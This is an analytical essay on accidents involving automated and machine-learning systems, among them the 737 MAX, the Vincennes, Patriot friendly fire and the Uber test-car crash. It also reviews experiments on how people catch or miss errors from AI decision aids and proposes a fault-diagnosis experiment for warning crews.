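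On the evening before the first crash, another Lion Air crew survived the same fault in the same aircraft. Three pilots were in the cockpit when MCAS began to push the nose down. They turned off the stabiliser motor and flew on to Jakarta. They did not need to know about MCAS, because pilots already had a procedure for turning off the motor whenever the stabiliser moved on its own.

Boeing's redesign made the fault easier to detect and less dangerous. The software now compares the two sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree by 5.5 degrees or more. The comparison can't identify which sensor is wrong, but it doesn't need to, because pilots can fly the aircraft safely without MCAS. To protect crews who never find the fault, the software also responds only once to each high reading and can no longer overpower a pilot pulling back on the control column.

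### Three explanations compared

Perrow would look for an unforeseen interaction in each accident, while high reliability researchers would look at the organisation and its training. *Machine Failing* proposes a third explanation, which Ding calls software development lifecycle theory. Armed forces have usually bought software through a "waterfall" process, in which they settle the requirements, contractors write the program and operators try it near the end. By then, major changes are slow and expensive. Ding argues that this process causes accidents in three ways: displays are confusing, nobody discovers how operators will use the system in practice, and known problems remain because it is too late to fix them.

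Ding does not discuss the 737 MAX, so the last row applies the theory to a case outside its original scope.

| Accident | Unforeseen interaction | Weak organisation or training | Operators shut out of design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | Strong if Aegis reused the track number; the stray transponder reply also fits | Partial: an adviser did not check the altitude, and the Sides did not share its judgment | Strong for the altitude display, weaker for the F-14 label |
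| Patriot, Tornado | Weak: both main faults were known | Strong: instructors taught trust and did not teach the known faults | Strong: the faults survived years of upgrades |
| Patriot, F/A-18 | Strong if nearby radars created a false track | Partial: the same training and culture | Partial: realistic trials with several batteries might have exposed it |
| 737 MAX | Weak: one bad sensor was enough | Strong for Boeing's safety assessment, disputed for the crews | Mixed: airline pilots did not know about MCAS, but test pilots had helped to shape it |

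No single explanation covers all the accidents, and the 737 MAX does not fit Ding's well. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful after its test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly at low speed, so pilots' feedback helped make the software more dangerous. Listening to operators helps only if someone also examines what happens when the new feature fails.

The theories also disagree about what people could have foreseen. On the Vincennes, engineers could have foreseen that operators would misjudge altitude trends, since Jaffe had complained about the display. They could also have foreseen that silently changing a track number would confuse people, and Dotterway's thesis adviser told Ding that such risks were well known. The Navy also had some warning about airliners, because in June 1988 a British Airways flight obeyed an American warship's instruction to turn and nearly collided with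 another airliner. But nobody could reasonably have predicted that an airliner would leave 27 minutes late, fly towards a ship in a gun battle and coincide with a military transponder reply from the ground.

The Army knew before the Tornado was shot down that transponders were unreliable and that the system misclassified aircraft. It could not have known which aircraft would be hit or when, but it did not need to know that to fix the software or warn the crews. The false tracks that may have caused the F/A-18's loss were harder to anticipate because they depended on where commanders placed the batteries. Boeing could have foreseen that a sensor on the 737 MAX would fail for some reason. A repair shop had miscalibrated the Lion Air sensor, while investigators still disagree about whether a bird or an electrical fault disabled the Ethiopian one. MCAS would have reacted in much the same way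 in each case.

The error about the airliner's altitude was the only fault in these accidents that a crew member could have checked by glancing at a working display. Checking the others required knowledge that designers or testers had but operators did not.

### How Ding tested the theory

Ding compared four cases: the Vincennes, the Patriot incidents of 2003, the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain with an oil tanker, and the software that the US Air Force used to plan the evacuation of Kabul in 2021. He used process tracing, which means working out the steps each theory predicts will lead to an event and then looking for evidence of them. His sources included declassified documents, archived discussions among computer specialists, and interviews with engineers and officials.

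These accidents were a harder test of Ding's theory because other writers had already explained them by complexity or poor training. In each one, he found that decisions made years earlier had limited what the crew could do. On the McCain, for example, designers had replaced mechanical controls with touch screens without consulting the Navy's specialists in how people use machines. When the Navy later surveyed its crews, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

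In Kabul, by contrast, a software team called Kessel Run fixed its planning tool within 12 hours after the number of flights overloaded it. The team had developed the tool in short cycles, with frequent comments from its users. The quick repair shows an advantage of staying in touch with users, but the evidence comes from only one operation lasting 17 days. A planning tool can also stop working for a few hours without killing anyone, and Ding accepts that the same approach may not suit nuclear command systems.

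Four cases, all American and three of them accidents, cannot show how much the development process matters. Waterfall development was the usual method, so it must also have produced many military systems that never had a serious accident, but Ding did not examine a sample of those. He also has no example of an accident in software that developers built in close contact with users. Although the theory can explain why every Aegis cruiser had the same display, it cannot explain why only one shot down an airliner.

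Ding would count an accident as strong evidence if it came from a known weakness that better training could not have addressed. The Patriot case does not quite meet that standard. Hawley blames training as well as design, and crews who knew that the software confused aircraft with missiles might have hesitated. Ding replies that even experienced operators would have had too little time and information to overrule the software. He may be right, given how isolated the batteries were, but nobody tested experienced crews in the same situation.

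Hindsight is another problem, because Jaffe described arguments from the 1970s in a 2023 interview, long after the accident had made them look important. Engineers on any large project propose many features that managers reject, and few people remember the ones that turned out not to matter. A General Accounting Office audit of Aegis testing, which Ding cites, is better evidence because the auditors did their interviews before the Vincennes accident. They found that crews in trials could often guess when and from where a simulated attack would come.

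### What the accident record leaves out

Accident reports are good at showing how an accident happened, particularly when a machine recorded it. The Pentagon first said publicly that the Iranian aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* describes how the investigation overturned each of these claims. Without the Aegis recordings, investigators would have had several witnesses who sincerely described a descent that never took place. The Patriot record is poorer, and the Defense Science Board warned that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had failed.

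The same reports give little evidence of how often operators fail to diagnose a fault. Suppose a type of fault occurs 100 times and crews diagnose it in time in 97 cases. Investigators write three reports, each describing a crew that failed. The reports could look the same if the fault had occurred only three times and no crew had diagnosed it in time, even though the rate of timely diagnosis would then be zero instead of 97%.

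The Patriot's friendly-fire rate depends on which incidents are counted and what they are divided by. *Machine Failing* counts three friendly-fire incidents among 12 Patriot engagements, or 25%, but this includes the F-16 incident, in which the Patriot did not fire. Hawley counts two among 11 engagements by American units, or 18%. Two shootdowns in 41,000 coalition flights is about one in 20,500. The 18% is more useful to a commander deciding whether to believe a Patriot that recommends firing, while a pilot planning a flight would care more about the rate per flight. Neither figure gives the share of wrong classifications that crews caught, because nobody published how often crews held fire after doubting the software.

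In the month before the Vincennes accident, Navy ships in the region issued 150 radio challenges to approaching aircraft. Of these, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. Crews chose which aircraft to challenge, and more than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf every week, so these figures could overstate how likely an aircraft in the region was to be military. The Navy did not report how many aircraft its crews had first misidentified and then identified correctly.

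The 737 MAX investigators documented three flights on which a bad sensor activated MCAS, and one of the three crews landed safely. Three flights are too few to estimate reliably how often crews would recover, but they contradict any assumption that nearly every crew would cope. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not change the software. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a correction, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

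The surviving Lion Air crew could have provided the most useful warning. They reported the disagreeing speed and altitude readings in the aircraft's maintenance log, but not the shaking control column or that they had turned off the stabiliser motor. Mechanics worked on the logged symptoms, and the next crew took off in the morning without knowing that turning off the motor had worked the night before.

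## Experiments with people using AI that can be wrong

Unlike accident reports, experiments can count the faults people catch as well as those they miss, because the researchers know when the AI is wrong and can see who notices. Researchers have run such experiments with nurses, trauma doctors, anaesthetic teams, engineering students and video-game players. Most tested whether people judged a patient or a plant correctly, which is related to diagnosing a fault in the AI but easier to measure.

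### How far a wrong prediction moves people

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University tested 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten historical intensive care cases and rated their concern for each patient on a ten-point scale. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the researchers' own account, describes four conditions: no AI, a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care, annotations marking the relevant data, and both the prediction and the annotations. Participants had the patient's vital signs and laboratory results in every condition.

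With the most correct predictions, participants did 53% to 67% better than they did without AI. With the most misleading ones, they did 96% to 120% worse. These figures do not count wrong answers. According to the caption on the researchers' chart, they compare the change in concern with how well participants told emergencies from non-emergencies without AI, which suggests a calculation like this:

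change in judgement = shift in concern in the right direction ÷ (average concern for emergencies − average concern for non-emergencies)

Both averages come from participants working without AI. Suppose they were 7 for emergencies and 4 for non-emergencies. A result of 100% worse would mean that the AI lowered concern for an emergency patient by the full three-point gap, from 7 to 4, so the participant would be no more worried about that patient than about a non-emergency patient. If the AI also raised concern for a non-emergency patient from 4 to 7, the participant would attend to the wrong patient first.

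The algorithm struggled with some cases that nurses found easy on their own. When a misleading prediction accompanied one of these cases, participants consistently got it wrong, rather than correcting the AI as one might have expected. This looks like automation bias, since the evidence against the prediction was on the screen. The researchers' later analyses suggest that participants could not reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones, and the researchers don't think participants were lazy or had decided to leave the judgement to the AI. If participants couldn't tell the difference, telling nurses to be more careful would probably not help much.

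An average would hide most of this. Suppose a prediction improves judgement by 60% when it is right and worsens it by 108% when it is wrong, and that it is right nine times in ten. The average effect is

0.9 × 60% − 0.1 × 108% ≈ 43% better

A hospital that measured only the average would see a large benefit and miss that its nurses had lost the ability to catch the remaining tenth.

The sample is large, but 12 licensed nurses are too few to show how experienced staff would do. There were also only ten patients, and the AI can have been at its most misleading for only some of them, so the worst figures may depend on the details of one or two cases. Participants were judging old records, so they could not check on the patient when they doubted a prediction, as a nurse on a ward could.

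Trauma doctors were much harder to mislead. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested 34 doctors and a nurse practitioner from six American hospital systems on 12 simulated cases based on real injured children. For each child, participants had to decide whether to give a blood transfusion and whether to call for a neurosurgical procedure. They heard a spoken report that lasted 91 seconds on average, then had 30 seconds on a countdown clock to decide.

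Participants had no AI in three cases. In three others, a display collected the child's signs and highlighted abnormal ones. In the last six, it also gave a recommendation on each decision when the report finished. The researchers simulated the AI so they could control its errors. Three of the 12 recommendations each participant received were wrong. The researchers told participants that the system might make mistakes, but not how often.

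The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the full display as with no AI. Without AI, participants were right about 55% of the time, only slightly better than chance, because the researchers had chosen difficult cases. With the full display they were right 64% to 68% of the time, depending on whether they decided before or after the spoken report ended. The display without recommendations did not significantly improve their decisions.

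In 71 decisions, a wrong recommendation appeared while the participant was still working on the case. The final answer was wrong in 34 of these, but in 26 of the 34 the participant had chosen that answer before the recommendation appeared. At most eight of the wrong answers can therefore have come from the recommendation, though it may have reassured participants in some of the other 26 decisions.

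Correct recommendations did not change many answers either. In 66 decisions, a participant had already chosen the wrong answer when a correct recommendation appeared, and the participant switched to the right one in only 15 of them. Those 15 are less than 4% of the 408 decisions made with the full display, but accuracy rose by roughly ten percentage points. In another 29 decisions, participants answered correctly the first time after seeing a correct recommendation, but some of them would have been right anyway. Mastrianni and colleagues also found no significant difference between the two AI displays. The experiment is good evidence that the full display helped, but weaker evidence that the recommendations were the reason.

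### Does time pressure explain the difference?

The trauma doctors were harder to mislead than the participants in the nursing study, even though they had about two minutes per case and neither the nursing researchers' article nor Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) mentions a time limit. This suggests that time pressure isn't the main reason people follow bad advice, but the groups also differed in other ways. The doctors were specialists, they knew the system could be wrong, and its wrong recommendations concerned borderline decisions, where either answer was plausible.

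The order of events may matter more than the time available. The trauma doctors heard the case before they received any advice, and in about half of the decisions they chose a first answer before hearing the physical examination findings.

Earlier experiments reviewed by Mastrianni and colleagues support the same conclusion. In one, participants received an AI prediction at the start of each task, and those with more time moved further away from wrong predictions. In another, participants made their own decision before receiving a recommendation, and more time made them more willing to change their minds and accept it. Time pressure apparently made people keep whichever answer they had first, whether it was the AI's or their own.

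This is a problem for a warning crew because a classifier's label is usually the first thing an operator learns about a new track. The Vincennes crew heard "F-14" early and then had only minutes to reconsider it. These experiments used ordinary volunteers on tasks such as counting objects and predicting students' results, so the effect on a trained crew could be smaller.

Designers could hide the label until the operator has made a first judgement, but studies of this approach found that people then accept less of the AI's advice, right or wrong, and like the system less. The first judgement also takes time. In the imaginary base's time budget, an operator had 70 seconds to look for a fault, and a 20-second first judgement would use more than a quarter of that. A third experiment in the same review found that people under time pressure answered faster, and with similar accuracy, when the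 advice came first.

People's earlier experience with an AI may also affect how much they rely on it. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) cites an experiment in which people checked whether a kitchen was following its rules. Those who saw a correct suggestion from the AI first later relied on it more, and showed more automation bias, than those who saw a wrong one first. A good warning system would give its operators months of correct labels before the first serious error.

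### When explanations help

The nursing experiment is strong evidence against relying on explanations, which designers often propose as a way to help people notice when an AI's reasons are bad. Adding annotations to the prediction did not significantly change the results, and Ohio State University reports that performance collapsed even when the annotated data did not support the prediction. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo said "swept everything else away". Without the bar, the annotations helped and harmed participants in a similar pattern but to a smaller degree.

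In other experiments, reviewed by Mastrianni and colleagues, explanations made people less likely to follow wrong advice in some studies and more likely in another. The effect may depend on whether the explanation lists the inputs that counted most or describes how the output would change if an input were different. It may also depend on the task, since people have more reason to study an explanation when the problem is hard or the reward is high. An explanation can also make medical staff more confident in an AI even when they consider the explanation poor.

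In *How a Clinical Decision Support System Changed the Diagnosis Process*, Wolf, Grundgeiger and colleagues show how an explanation can affect diagnosis in an emergency. They put 14 teams, each with an anaesthetist and a nurse, in a simulated operating theatre in Germany. After two minutes, the patient began to develop malignant hyperthermia, a rare and life-threatening reaction to some anaesthetic gases. Its early signs fit many other conditions.

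Seven teams had a screen called Cassandra. When a team entered a suspected diagnosis, Cassandra showed its symptoms as boxes, coloured green if present, along with the six most likely alternative diagnoses. A researcher in another room secretly supplied the updates that a finished system would produce automatically.

All of the aided teams ordered an analysis of the patient's arterial blood, which makes the diagnosis much more reliable, while some of the unaided teams did not. Nurses with the screen took a larger part in the diagnosis and reported a lower workload. But the aided teams were no faster, taking 545 seconds on average to settle on the diagnosis and order the antidote, compared with 519 seconds for the unaided teams.

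With seven teams on each side, that comparison says very little. The times varied so much (standard deviations of 173 and 284 seconds) that the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about

26 ± 2.18 × √(173² ÷ 7 + 284² ÷ 7) ≈ 26 ± 274 seconds

The screen could have saved four minutes or cost five.

Unaided teams often guessed the diagnosis early and turned off the anaesthetic gas at once. The aided teams turned it off later because they were busy confirming the diagnosis. Stopping the gas and switching to another anaesthetic has little downside even if the guess is wrong, so a symptom-based procedure would put such an action first. The explanation encouraged people to finish a diagnosis that they did not yet need. Wolf and colleagues describe no deliberate errors in Cassandra, so the experiment cannot show whether the extra checking would have exposed one.

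An explanation probably helps most when it directs people to evidence from outside the AI and they have time to get it. The list of symptoms led the teams to a blood test, whose result did not depend on Cassandra. The nursing students could not order a new test and had only annotations on data they already had. American officers had outside evidence in 1980, when they compared a false display with data directly from the satellites.

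According to Ohio State University, its team's preliminary list of design principles begins with the idea that a machine should show people how its picture of the world differs from the real one, even when it cannot detect the difference itself. One way to apply this would be to show each sensor's own detection beside the classifier's label.

### Advice in a simulated control room

Experiments in control rooms come closer to a coupled system, because one equipment fault affects several readings and sets off several alarms. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 92 volunteers at the Politecnico di Torino, mostly chemical engineering students, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms. After less than an hour of training, each faced three equipment faults in runs of 15 to 18 minutes. The first was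 a failed pressure controller, the second a failed nitrogen valve, and the third a failed temperature controller that caused a flood of alarms and could overheat the reactor.

The volunteers worked in four groups. The first had paper procedures and alarms that were not ranked by importance. The second had the same procedures with colour-coded alarms, and the third had its procedures on a screen. The fourth had on-screen procedures and an AI panel that named the root cause and recommended a control setting, sometimes before any alarm sounded. Comparing the third and fourth groups isolates the effect of the AI.

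*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) reports that comparison for 47 of the participants. Those with the AI reacted and recovered faster, kept closer to the correct control settings, faced fewer alarms and reported a lighter workload. But the consequences for the plant, such as a shutdown or an overheated reactor, were nearly the same in both groups.

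The participants with AI also scored lower on situational awareness, their grasp of what was happening and what would happen next. Eye-tracking showed that during critical alarms they looked mainly at the AI's suggestion and the controls. This fits the worry that people who follow a machine stop working out for themselves what the plant is doing. However, the paper's abstract reports an increase in situational awareness. Amazu and colleagues also asked the groups different questions, which could explain the lower score as easily as the AI could. Participants without AI had to say which alarm to check first and why, while those with AI had to say what the AI's advice was about.

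In this experiment the faults were all in the plant, and Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's recommended settings as ideal. The same is apparently true of an earlier nuclear experiment they cite, by Hsieh and others in 2012. In that experiment, 32 graduate students used a program that helped them identify the right procedure for an abnormal event. The program cut both their errors and their decision time by 25%. These results support the claim that software can give operators more time, as long as the software is right.

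Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* that several of the Turin volunteers did not notice the AI's suggestion straight away and that many preferred the ordinary procedures. Some turned to the AI only when they realised they had no time to work through a procedure, which was also when they were least able to check it.

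Some participants tried to follow both the AI's advice and the procedures and became confused. The advice was largely a shorter version of the procedures, and neither was wrong, but participants sometimes thought the two conflicted and stopped using the AI.

During the alarm flood, a supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm and ignore the others, but none of the participants did so exclusively. Participants might not have followed the same correct instruction from an AI either. Amazu and colleagues did not count most of these behaviours, so their study shows what can go wrong but not how often.

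### Blaming the wrong adviser

A warning system may contain several learned components, and an operator who knows that something went wrong still has to work out which one to distrust. Parakh and Feigh studied a version of this problem with a naval battle game. Each player had five aircraft to divide between defending an aircraft carrier and attacking the enemy's. Once a minute, one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft should defend and another recommended how many should attack, and the player had 30 seconds to decide. A game lasted up to seven minutes. The analysis covers 26 people who played six games each.

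The defensive adviser was the main problem. It tended to recommend sending several aircraft as soon as the enemy arrived, but players scored better when they launched their defenders later and a few at a time. The timing of attacks mattered less. Players should therefore have changed how they defended after a bad game. Many kept the same defence and delayed their attacks instead, a change that was much less common after a good game.

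Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong part of their strategy because the score arrived only after a series of connected decisions. This is plausible, but they inferred the blame from how people played next. A player who understood that the defence had failed might also have held back attackers to keep aircraft in reserve, a possible motive that they mention. After each game, they asked players when each AI had given bad advice. Those answers would be more direct evidence, but the analysis relies on moves and scores.

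Two features of the game also made the lesson harder to learn. The final screen showed every negative score as zero, so a narrow defeat could look like a heavy one. The poorly trained version of the AI appeared only in the easiest games, so a player could do better with bad advice than with better advice.

Real crews have a harder version of this problem because they may wait days for engineers to find the cause of a false alarm, as American officers did in June 1980. If they meanwhile blame a working sensor for a classifier's mistake, they may ignore that sensor the next time it is right. A crew could avoid this if the system recorded each component's output and let them replay the alarm.

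### Joint activity testing

The Ohio State team concludes from its work that testing an AI by itself cannot show how people will perform with it. Its alternative, joint activity testing, dates from 2020. Testers collect cases of increasing difficulty from the field in question, including some that the AI handles well, some that it handles moderately well and some that it gets badly wrong. People then work through the cases with and without the AI, and the testers compare the results separately for each level of AI performance. The minimum requirements, according to Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025), are to test people and AI together and to cover the full range from strong to weak AI performance.

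An invented example shows why the levels must stay separate. An air-defence crew identifies 80% of tracks correctly without AI. Its commanders are choosing between a display that shows a large label and one that shows a smaller label beside the raw sensor data:

| How well the AI handles the track | Crew alone | Large label | Small label with sensor data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well | 80% | 98% | 92% |
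| Moderately | 80% | 85% | 84% |
| Badly | 80% | 30% | 72% |

If the AI does well on 90% of tracks, moderately on 8% and badly on 2%, the crew is right 96% of the time with the large label and 91% with the small one. If an opponent then introduces a new missile, and the AI does well on only 70% of tracks, moderately on 10% and badly on 20%, the crew is right 83% of the time with the large label and 87% with the small one. Commanders who had seen only the first averages would have bought the display with the large label, which works less well after the distribution shift.

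AI Frontiers describes this method as slow and expensive compared with automatic tests of an algorithm, and says it takes considerable expertise. The laboratory's earlier projects mostly had 20 to 30 participants, and it could recruit 462 for the nursing study partly because the experiment was connected to a course. Testers also have to find the cases on which the AI fails. They can search historical records for these, but they may miss failures that only new conditions would cause.

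Morey, Rayo and Woods accept this limit and argue against simply patching each failure that a test reveals, since a patch can introduce others. They would use the results to help people recognise and recover from failures that nobody predicted. This aim is close to diagnosability, but the nursing study measured how concerned participants were about a patient, so a nurse who ignored a bad prediction by luck would score as well as one who knew it was bad. To measure diagnosability, testers would also have to record whether participants recognised that the AI was wrong, what they thought was wrong with it, and how long they took.

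### An experiment with a planted fault

The experiments each contain part of what a test of warning systems needs:

| Participants | Time allowed | Was the AI wrong? | What they had to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing students and nurses | No limit mentioned | In some cases | The patient's condition |
| Trauma doctors | About two minutes per case | 3 of 12 recommendations | The treatment |
| Anaesthetic teams | No fixed limit, but the patient was deteriorating | No deliberate errors described | The diagnosis |
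| Control-room volunteers | 15 to 18 minutes | Treated as ideal | The plant fault and its remedy |
| Game players | 30 seconds per decision | Often poor advice | Where to send aircraft |

None of these experiments planted a fault in an AI component of a coupled system and timed how long people took to find it. The nuclear simulator studies that timed licensed crews planted faults in the plant, and the crews had no machine-learning component to diagnose. The central question of how machine learning affects people's ability to diagnose faults therefore remains open, although researchers already have the equipment and methods to answer it.

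A suitable experiment would put trained air-defence or missile-warning crews in a simulator with two versions of the same system, one using a learned classifier and fusion model and the other using hand-written rules. In some runs the researchers would plant a fault, such as a shifted sensor, late data from one radar, or an object unlike anything in the training data. Other runs would combine two of these faults to test Perrow's claim about interacting failures. Crews would have 60, 120 or 240 seconds to decide.

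The researchers would record separately whether the crew took the right action and whether they identified the cause in time. Asking the crew during the run whether something is wrong would prompt them to look for a fault, so it would be better to time the diagnosis from recordings of their conversation and console, and to question them afterwards. The researchers should also count how often crews blame a healthy component.

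Faults would have to be uncommon, or crews would start each run expecting one. Suppose that one run in ten contains a fault, and that each run takes three minutes. A crew could complete 60 runs in three hours, six of them faulty. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in timely diagnoses from 70% to 50%, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of faulty runs needed with each version is about

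[1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5)]² ÷ 0.2² ≈ 93

That makes 186 faulty runs, or 31 crews, for a single length of window. The number needed would probably be higher, because runs by the same crew are similar, and comparing three windows would take several times as many. This is a large experiment for a crew simulator, though the nursing study had 462 participants. Real crews also meet faults much less often than once in ten alarms, so the results would probably still overstate how well they perform.

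The results across the windows would show which kind of remedy to try. If participants did worse with the learned version at 60 seconds but equally well with both versions at 240, its faults would be diagnosable but slow to find, and more slack or better-ordered checks could solve the problem. If they did worse with it by the same amount at every length, extra time would not be enough, and designers would have to make the faults visible. Repeating the runs with each sensor's data shown beside the fused picture would test one way to do that. If participants did as well or better with the learned version throughout, including when two faults occurred together, that would be good evidence against the claim that machine learning makes warning systems harder to diagnose.

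## Records of machine learning in use

Companies, hospitals and armed forces use machine learning in live systems, and investigators, researchers and journalists have documented some of the failures. For one of these cases to meet Perrow's strict definition of a normal accident, several failures must have interacted in a way that nobody foresaw and that baffled the people on duty.

### The Uber test car

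On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A single operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The timeline below comes from NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the accident report of the US National Transportation Safety Board:

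| Seconds before impact | Software's label for the pedestrian | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
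| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane, so the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, with no room left to steer around it; a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The delay ends, an alarm sounds and the software plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | The operator turns the wheel |

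The software predicted an object's path from its label and its earlier positions. Whenever the label changed, it discarded those positions and treated the object as new. The label for a woman walking steadily across the road kept changing, so the software repeatedly lost the record of her movement. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

The NTSB describes automated driving as relying on machine learning but does not say which parts of Uber's software were learned, though classification is the most likely. The software kept changing the pedestrian's label and discarded the earlier positions each time. Either fault would have mattered less without the other, but together they hid the pedestrian's movement for about four seconds.

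Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During the delay, the software checked the hazard without braking or notifying the operator. It would then brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Braking within the software's limits could not prevent it, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles an hour.

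The Volvo's own emergency braking might have saved the pedestrian, but Uber had set it to switch off whenever the self-driving software was in control, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes were not able to prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's walk. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 miles an hour in the other three. Those simulations assumed perfect sensors, but a British laboratory's track test with a dummy also found that the standard car would stop in time or slow down considerably.

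The operator's tablet showed the route and the car's progress along it, so she apparently could not have followed the system's changing labels for the pedestrian. But she could have watched the road, and the NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start braking. The operator was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, and looked up about one second before the impact.

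NTSB's estimate allows 2.1 seconds for the car to stop, which is cautious, because a braking car needs less road than one travelling at full speed for the same time. At 44 miles an hour (64.5 feet per second) and the measured braking of 0.92 g (29.6 feet per second squared), the stopping distance is

v² ÷ 2a = 64.5² ÷ (2 × 29.6) ≈ 70 feet

The car covered 70 feet in about 1.1 seconds. Ignoring the time that brakes take to reach full force, a driver could have stopped by braking 1.1 seconds before impact. The operator's first warning came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for her to stop the car. In Volvo's simulation, the standard car would have warned its driver 2.5 seconds before impact, leaving about 1.4 seconds to react.

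The crash meets the first part of Perrow's definition, since several faults interacted, but it fits the rest poorly. Uber trained its operators to expect people crossing in the wrong place. It had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in the previous year, and had still cut the crew from two people to one. The operator was not watching the road, so the fault did not baffle her, and an attentive operator could have braked for a person in the road without diagnosing anything. Leveson's account fits better, because the car reported no sensor or system failure and the software handled the emergency as its designers had specified.

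The NTSB found that the probable cause of the fatal 2018 Uber test-car crash in Tempe, Arizona, was the operator's distraction by her phone, and that Uber's poor safety culture contributed. It also cited research showing that people get worse at noticing an automated system's failures when those failures are rare. Uber's cars had driven the same route about 50,000 times. A missile-warning crew whose classifier is nearly always right would have the same difficulty, even with no phone to distract them.

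### Driverless cars since 2018

Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when its label changes, to allow for people crossing anywhere, and to brake even when braking can only reduce the impact. It phased out the one-second delay and left Volvo's emergency braking switched on.

The larger change since then is that many cars now drive without an operator. In 2019, the NTSB wrote that every production vehicle on public roads still needed a person to watch the road or take over. By June 2026, cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Based on Waymo's figures, they had about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, while average human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance.

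Waymo made the comparison itself, but it used crash reports that the road safety regulator, NHTSA, requires, and it publishes the data for others to check. Waymo concedes that there is no perfect comparison with human drivers. Its human figures come from police records, which miss many crashes, and it corrects for this only in the count that includes injuries of every severity. Experts quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) also say that the cars have so far driven in limited conditions.

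Engineers still struggle to fix some faults in Waymo's cars. Waymo issued a recall in December 2025 because its cars sometimes slowed or stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and then drove past it. It had finished updating the software the month before. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, most of the violations happened after the update, and in November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the remedy had worked. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

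Later in November 2026 Waymo issued two more recalls, described in The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. One came after cars repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes. California barred the company from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. The other followed a collision in which a car was following a police officer's directions until something blocked its view of the officer. If the software dropped the instruction when the car lost sight of the officer, the fault would resemble Uber's, since both cars would have discarded information they still needed.

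None of these cases looks like a normal accident. The school-bus fault was a single, recurring error that people had already noticed, which makes it closer to Downer's epistemic accident. Because the car has no operator, engineers diagnose such a fault, and they have months rather than seconds to do it. The school-bus recall suggests that even months may not be enough to repair it completely.

### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

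Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection, and patients who get antibiotics early are more likely to survive. In 2018 the medical-records company Epic released a statistical model that warned staff which patients were at risk, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model performed poorly in the first external tests. In 38,455 hospital stays, it detected 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, according to figures quoted in *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*.

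A model that warned of sepsis used antibiotic orders as an input, so it partly detected what doctors already suspected. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary, reports that the model's accuracy at picking out high-risk patients was 87% overall, but 63% on data from before staff suspected sepsis and 53% on data from before they ordered a blood culture. A doctor who treated the alert as independent confirmation would often have been relying on their own or a colleague's suspicion.

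Epic released a new sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 health organisations still had the old one. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the new model on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems that had just switched to it (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026).

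They measured how well it separated patients with the AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen sepsis patient a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without sepsis. Guessing would score 0.5. The new model scored between 0.82 and 0.92, and it beat the old one at every site. To compare the sites, Wong and colleagues set each alert threshold so that the model would catch 60% of cases:

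| Health system | Threshold, out of 100 | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Alerts per case caught within 12 hours | Median warning before sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 14 | 13% | 35 | 7.3 hours |
| Oregon | 29 | 26% | 26 | 10.3 hours |
| Emory | 37 | 25% | 22 | 1.9 hours |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 20% | 21 | 4.2 hours |

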